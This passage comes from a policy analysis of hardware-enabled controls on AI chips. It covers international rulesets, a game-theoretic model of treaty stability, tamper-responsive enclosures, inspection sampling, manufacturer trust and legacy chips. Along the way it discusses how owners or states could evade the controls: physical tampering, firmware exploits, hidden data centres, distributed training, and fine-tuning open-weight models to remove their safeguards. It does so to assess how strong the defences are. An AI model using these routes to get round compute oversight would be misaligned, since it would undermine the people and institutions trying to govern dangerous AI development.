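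Approved models pose a similar problem, because the authority could not withdraw its signature if testers later found a model dangerous. Someone also has to decide who may sign. If every government could approve workloads for its own chips, each could exempt itself from the international rules.

### Forbidding future rules

Another way to limit the key holders is to forbid certain rules in advance, as Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts would. Dalrymple's original vision depended on this, because without it a later update could make the chips report to an authority. That concern is realistic, since *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments could require new AI chips to attest securely to their location in order to function.

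A ban on reporting is easy to state in English but hard to enforce in a chip. Compare two possible rules:

- Send the chip's location to the regulator every day.
- Run only after receiving a signed permission, issued today, that names this chip.

The first requires a report. The second does not mention one, but the owner can get the permission only by telling somebody that the chip exists and is about to run. A filter that searched for instructions to send data would miss the second, so the chip needs a definition of reporting that also covers indirect methods.

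For this reason, Petrie and colleagues say rulesets would need a formal language with precise definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch". If the language could express any program, computability theory would rule out a perfect filter for rules, as it does for software. A simpler language would make such a filter possible but might not be able to express a useful rule about next year's training methods.

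The firmware that checks new rulesets must also be permanent. If the key holders could update it, they could remove the ban in one update and add the reporting rule in the next. But permanent firmware cannot be corrected, so its programmers would have to get both the code and the definitions right before the first chip was sold. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions, and add that the people who set the rules may not want to limit their own power.

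A ratchet, which allows the rules to become more permissive but never stricter, is easier to build. Leaving updates voluntary has nearly the same effect, since owners will install only the updates that benefit them. A ratchet would prevent the key holders from adding a reporting requirement later, but also from responding to a new danger or forcing owners to repair a security flaw.

A ratchet would therefore have to start with strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a serious AI accident, new chips might at first block all large workloads, and later updates would permit those shown to be safe. This is default-deny again, with the key holders deciding what counts as safe. Existing chips would still run without these restrictions, which would make the change less abrupt but less effective.

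### Would states keep to the agreement?

An international ruleset will last only if its members would rather keep it than break it. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rival blocs. If both keep the rules, each receives 1. If one breaks them, both enter a race to develop AI. The race may end in a catastrophe, in which case both receive 0. Otherwise one bloc wins and the loser receives 0.

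Let *W* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the bloc that broke the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is worth *W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* on average, so neither bloc gains from it if

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1.

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The agreement is then stable if *q* is less than

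1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74.

They conclude that it can survive if members detect violations quickly enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning below about 74%. Their summary gives the value of winning as "≥1.5 times", but the calculation only works if it is at most 1.5 times.

They also state that the agreement is stable for any *q* if *d* is greater than 1/*W*, but their inequality gives *d* > 1 − 1/*W*. Suppose *W* is 3 and *d* is 0.4. This meets their stated condition, because 0.4 is more than 1/3, but a bloc certain to win any race that did not end in catastrophe would expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from breaking the agreement. The error does not affect the main example.

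The result depends heavily on the value of winning. The table shows how high a cheat's chance of winning can be before cheating becomes worthwhile.

| Value of winning | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

A cheater probably has at least an even chance against an equal rival, so the agreement is unstable in both cases on the bottom row. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that *W* might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between that attitude and indifference to expansion, without evidence about how any particular government thinks.

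For the chance of catastrophe, they cite a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the risk of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They argue that the risk would be higher without international cooperation. But a government's decision depends on what its leaders believe, and those leaders may be much less worried than researchers.

The model also gives defeat and catastrophe the same value, 0, though Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed. If defeat were worth 0.5, the limit in the main example would fall from 74% to 61%.

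Another problem is that the model assumes the other side is certain to keep the agreement. Suppose the first bloc to cheat has a 70% chance of winning. Cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.945, which is less than 1, so the agreement appears stable. But a bloc that stays loyal while the other cheats can expect only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.405. If each bloc thinks the other is more than about 9% likely to cheat first, cheating first becomes the better choice. Rival governments often suspect each other more than that, so the agreement would need convincing verification from the beginning.

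A country with a large lead may not join. With an 80% chance of winning, it could expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing. Aarne and Petrie point out that it might still join if it considered the race more dangerous, or if its rival offered concessions. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 20% instead of 10%, it would expect only 0.96 from racing.

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare enforced rulesets with agreements based only on verification. Under verification, a state can abandon the limits as soon as it catches a rival cheating, so the cheater gains little. If chips enforce the rules, the victim first has to unlock its own chips or obtain a new ruleset, and the cheater may hold a signature needed to do so, which it could withhold to keep everyone else bound. They therefore think that verification would probably be more stable, although it could also collapse faster, because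 every member would still have unrestricted chips ready for a race.

### Sovereignty and concentrated power

These calculations leave out countries with no vote. During assembly, the manufacturer would load the key holders' public keys into each guarantee processor, so the states that control chip production would strongly influence who became a key holder. A country that only bought chips would have to follow rules that others could change. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that poorer countries might have to use verification systems that they cannot govern. It proposes regional bodies, under organisations such as the African Union, to check compliance and settle disputes. These bodies would give poorer countries some control over how the rules are applied, but not necessarily over their content.

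Governments could endanger citizens by using the same controls for other purposes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites warnings that officials could monitor or shut down computing they find inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies that compete with those the government favours. The paper proposes public logs of every enforcement action, independent auditors, and formal seats for civil society groups.

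It also proposes sunset clauses, under which the rules lapse unless legislators renew them. When a law expires, people are usually free to do what it prohibited, but under forced updates, a chip stops working when its ruleset expires. If the chip became unrestricted at that point, a few key holders could lift the rules for everyone by refusing to renew them. Designers have to decide whether that would be worse than chips stopping.

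Aarne and Petrie reply that they would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal phones or computers, and would write limits on its use into national laws or constitutions. Changes to the rules would need several states' consent. For individual operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a government could not disable a critic's chips unless all the others also refused to sign. The same arrangement would protect a dangerous project backed by just one of those states. The quorum that Petrie suggests for licences would make it easier to stop both the critic and the dangerous project.

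They also argue that a system used only for verification gives governments no new power to coerce, because owners always know what they are disclosing and can refuse. The chip does work this way, but refusing a government may be no easier than refusing the bank in Schoen's example.

Their last reply is that governments will adopt something like this only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and would then impose some form of control anyway. A shared system might then be more private and less one-sided than American export controls. This is a reasonable argument for choosing a quorum over a single government's key, but a less convincing one for building the system before governments agree on the danger, because a government that gained control of it could use it for purposes unrelated to AI safety.

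## Tampering, supply chains and chips without the check

A hardware rule, whoever controls it, binds only people who cannot remove it from their chips and cannot get chips without it.

Device security usually protects an owner from somebody else. A phone's owner wants the lock to work, and a thief typically has one phone and little time. When a chip enforces a rule about AI, the attacker may be the owner. A company that has bought 10,000 accelerators can keep them for years in a building that nobody else enters, and it can afford to ruin a few dozen while practising. A state may also have specialised laboratories for taking chips apart.

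According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI systems from very capable attackers, the makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attacks out of the threats they plan for. Researchers have published attacks that defeated protections on commercial confidential-computing hardware.

Ansari distinguishes attackers by their resources. Companies that want to avoid a fee or a reporting duty would mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections can largely stop them if manufacturers apply those protections properly. Well-funded private groups could also attack some chips physically. States could probably defeat any single chip, but they would have to repeat the work on each one, so this would be a poor way to unlock the thousands of accelerators that a large training run needs. For that, a state would do better to tamper with the design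 before the chips were made.

### From sensor to shutdown

A secure enclosure that reacts to tampering works roughly like this:

1. The walls of the casing contain a fine electrical conductor that winds back and forth across the whole surface. A circuit inside measures it continuously.
2. Cutting or drilling the wall changes the measurement. Other sensors monitor temperature, voltage, radiation and laser light, and a battery keeps them all running when somebody unplugs the machine.
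3. If a reading leaves its normal range, the device erases its secret keys. It can then no longer sign attestations or decrypt a model's weights.
4. If the rule also has to prevent future use, the device permanently disables the accelerator.

The last step matters because erasing the keys protects secrets but leaves the chip working. An owner who didn't need attestations could take the accelerator out of its casing and train whatever they liked. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes several ways to disable the chip. A manufacturer could add a charged capacitor to existing designs to send a damaging surge through the chip. New chips could instead contain millions of tiny connections that a high voltage would permanently change, leaving the chip unable to work.

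Another kind of enclosure needs no battery. The device calculates its secret key from physical properties of the casing, such as the exact electrical behaviour of the conductor in the walls, so opening the casing changes the key. This kind of enclosure can take seconds to respond, whereas active sensors take about a thousandth of a second. The key must also protect something the accelerator cannot work without, such as its firmware. If one of the manufacturer's employees leaked an unencrypted copy of that firmware, attackers could use it on every chip they opened.

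Banks and governments have long used similar casings for the small processors that hold their most important keys. In April 2025, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. *Technical Options* nevertheless expects states can defeat the best current enclosures, and says it is hard to estimate what this would cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop that included hardware security researchers, lists protection against such attackers as an open problem.

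### Seals and inspections

A simpler casing would only show afterwards that somebody had opened it. It needs no battery and no way of destroying the chip, so engineers could probably develop it sooner. Ansari thinks evidence of tampering is the right standard for a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals, cameras and visits to make it likely that a country will be caught if it diverts nuclear material, but doesn't make diversion physically impossible.

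Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators and the owner has tampered with 500 of them. If an inspector examines 60 at random, the chance of missing all 500 is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 1 in 20.

If the owner has tampered with only one chip, the inspector has a 0.6% chance of picking it. Inspections therefore work much better for enforcing a cap on training, which an owner can break only with many chips, than for enforcing a rule against copying weights.

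The inspector needs a list of chips and their owners to choose chips at random, though Dalrymple had hoped to do without one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device also record when it was switched off, and that its owner explain the gaps, since an owner would probably cut the power before tampering. Seals deter only owners who fear a penalty if tampering is discovered, so somebody must be able and willing to impose one.

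### Heat, repairs and false alarms

One of Nvidia's B200 accelerators can give off 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and the enclosure has to let that heat out. If the enclosure sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, air or liquid has to cross the wall without leaving an opening for tools. *Technical Options* suggests passing air through metal foam that has no straight path across it, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that releases its heat at the wall.

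Repairs are harder to arrange, because a technician who can open the casing could also tamper with the contents. If each accelerator has its own casing, a failure loses only that accelerator. Larger casings are easier to design, but more chips can fail inside them. If a casing holds a rack of 72 accelerators and each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that none fails in the first year is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%, and after five years about 16 would have failed. The manufacturer could include spares, if the remaining chips can work around the failed ones. Working around them is easier in Nvidia's racks, where the chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's, where each chip passes data to its neighbours.

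False alarms would be affordable if they were rare and independent of each other. If there were a million accelerators worth $30,000 each, and one in 10,000 destroyed itself by mistake every year, the loss would be $3 million a year on hardware worth $30 billion. But a cooling failure or a faulty batch of sensors could set off thousands at once. A saboteur who got into a rival's data centre could also trigger the response deliberately with a drill, and if the guarantee processor could order the destruction, a hacker might manage it from another country. It would be safer to let only the physical sensors trigger the response, although this would not stop the saboteur.

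As a rough guess, *Technical Options* puts the acceptable increase in a data centre's costs at 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if there is high-level support.

### Checks outside the chip

Protecting the casing is not enough if the check inside has flaws. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied six ways for states to verify each other's compliance, and had little confidence in the security features of current and forthcoming AI chips. They give several reasons:

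- Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly got around the protections of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some products have improved, including the iPhone.
- Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products before release. AI chips also tend to lack a separate region used only for security, which would be simpler to protect.
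- Security can make a chip slower or delay its release, and customers pay for speed.
- A state may distrust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and the people who operate it.
- A flaw in the hardware may mean replacing every chip. For 4 million of Nvidia's H100s at $30,000 each, that would cost $120 billion, and by one estimate Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone.

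Baker and colleagues therefore also propose devices outside the chip, which engineers can design for security alone and attach to accelerators already in use. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between machines. Other sensors would measure power use to show whether the chips were doing more work than their owner had declared. A small group of computers that both sides had secured could then rerun random parts of the declared work and compare the results.

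These devices have to infer what the chips are doing, so they can overlook a modest amount of hidden work. They also collect too much data to store. A tap on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, and the links between neighbouring accelerators are about ten times as fast.

The remaining methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage, which all depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and a secret project of that size would have to keep every participant quiet. These methods need little new technology, but they will become less reliable if AI takes over more of the work.

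The outlook for separate monitoring hardware is fairly good. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that states could verify rules about data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install the hardware. Like seals, though, it can detect violations but not prevent them.

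### Trusting the manufacturer

Secure boot, attestation and operating licences depend on keys that the manufacturer puts in the chip. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that the secret numbers burned into a chip protect its users only as long as nobody else knows them. A manufacturer that kept a copy could sign false attestations, and a government could order it to do so. A hidden design flaw would be even more useful to a state, because it would work on every chip.

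Publishing the design makes such flaws harder to hide. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, which outsiders can examine and manufacturers can build into their own chips. Aarne and Petrie think that patient, public review could produce much more secure hardware than companies racing to release their next product. But publication alone may not reassure a rival, since many people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted a subtle weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the hardware together and justify every choice to one another.

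Two states that could not manage this might each supply a guarantee processor. Both processors would check the same work, and the device would lock if their results differed, so neither state could secretly let a forbidden job through. But either state could stop the chips by making its own processor give a different result. With three processors, the device could follow the majority instead.

Inspectors also can't tell from a public design what the factory made. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip might contain a genuine open-source root of trust that controls nothing. To check, inspectors can destroy a sample of chips, removing one layer at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. They then reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the design. This is slow because a modern chip can have about 100 layers, but a laboratory with 100 copies of the chip could examine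 a different layer of each at the same time.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in 1,000, with the most expensive imaging perhaps limited to some of those. If an attacker slips 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The chance that inspectors examine at least one altered chip is over 99% if 5,000 chips have been altered, but only 0.1% if just one has. They also have to recognise the alteration.

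Monitoring the factory would make altered chips harder to produce. Aarne and Petrie would lock the manufacturing equipment to the approved design and station a representative of each major bloc on site. Finished chips would go to testing laboratories at random, and then to customers at random, so that an attacker could not arrange to buy the altered ones. These measures look workable for a small guarantee processor made in a few factories, but they would be much more intrusive for the accelerator itself, whose design is secret. They also require permanent inspectors, so even if chips could run without an authority's permission, the scheme would still need an authority to certify them.

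### Firmware and AI that finds flaws

AI developers reported strong hacking abilities in their 2026 models. These abilities matter most for the checker's firmware, because it is software that the models can read and test. A physical attack disables the check on one chip, but a firmware flaw may let an attacker disable it on every chip of the same type.

The manufacturer can use the same models first, to find and fix flaws before it sells the chip. It may also have source code and design documents that attackers lack, unless the design is open. After the sale, the attacker has the advantage, because the manufacturer has to find and repair every serious flaw and the attacker needs only one. This strengthens the case for forced updates, although they cannot change the permanent code in the root of trust.

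That code should therefore be as short as possible, and preferably come with a proof that it meets its specification. AI is making such proofs easier to produce, as the work on Keel showed. There is much less evidence that AI can check a whole accelerator. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of the field, lists basic open questions, including how to prevent false claims in AI-generated checks and how to measure whether the methods work. Its case study covers a single module of an open-source accelerator.

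### Chips already in use

Even a perfect check would not constrain chips that lack it. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing AI chips, based largely on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections. Governments could recall some of these chips and fit them with guarantee processors. The census would probably be fairly complete, since a small number of large companies own most of the chips, but it could not rule out a secret government data centre.

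An example shows how quickly new chips might replace the old ones. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 10 million accelerators, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, when work on the check begins. Development takes three years, after which every new accelerator has the check and nobody retires or modifies an old one. The table gives the share of all AI computing power that still lacks the check.

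| Years since work began | If total computing power doubles every year | If it grows by 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 5 | 25% | 51% |
| 7 | 6% | 26% |

Fast growth shrinks the unchecked share quickly, but it also means that companies buy more unchecked chips during development. In the middle column, the world has the equivalent of 80 million of them by the third year. If somebody hid 1% of these and ran them together at full speed, the hidden chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three and a half hours. If chips last six years, the last unchecked ones would stop working nine years after the project began.

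Hidden chips may not need to be in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether this method can keep up with the largest data centres.

Ansari estimates that on-chip metering and similar mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to research and develop, and that it would then take about four more years until enough chips have them. Both figures come from CNAS's January 2024 report, so Ansari's estimate is not independent confirmation. If companies started at the beginning of 2027, enough chips would have the mechanisms between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. SL5 Standard for AI Security warns that a customer who wants a security feature has to approach the manufacturer while it is still planning the chip, and cannot make up for starting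 late.

### Gaming chips and other manufacturers

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer GPUs. For AI, Nvidia's best gaming chips are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips, and may offer better value. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought large numbers of them for AI training, which breaks Nvidia's terms. But Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies and inspectors to notice if a state or large company did this on a significant scale. Recalling the gaming chips that people already own would be impractical, so a check in new ones would do little to stop a criminal who needs only a few.

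They think this is acceptable because criminals would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models, which the protected chips would keep encrypted. Encryption doesn't help with open-weight models, the danger that led Russell to propose hardware checks. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model, so someone with a published model and some gaming chips might be able to remove its safeguards without using a chip that has the check.

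A country that can make its own advanced chips can make them without the check. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make the more advanced chips in 2023, but Ansari warns that this concentration may fade at about the time the hardware is ready. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which excessively tight export controls cause a rival country to innovate faster, and a compulsory foreign check could similarly make the concentration fade sooner.

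### When dangerous models need less computation

Chips without the check become more useful to an attacker as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, and better methods halve that every year. A hundred of these old chips would need more than three years to train it today. After seven years, training would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and the same hundred chips could finish in nine days.

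Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help everybody. Whoever has the most computing power will still have the most capable models and can use them to build defences, so it may be enough to govern the largest projects at any given time. This is convincing for competition between states, where each side cares about being ahead, but less so for biological weapons. A model that can help somebody make one remains just as helpful after better models appear, unless people have used those better models to develop a vaccine or some other protection.

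Regulators could instead lower the threshold each year as the methods improve. This would block more ordinary work, and chips without the check would still not enforce it.
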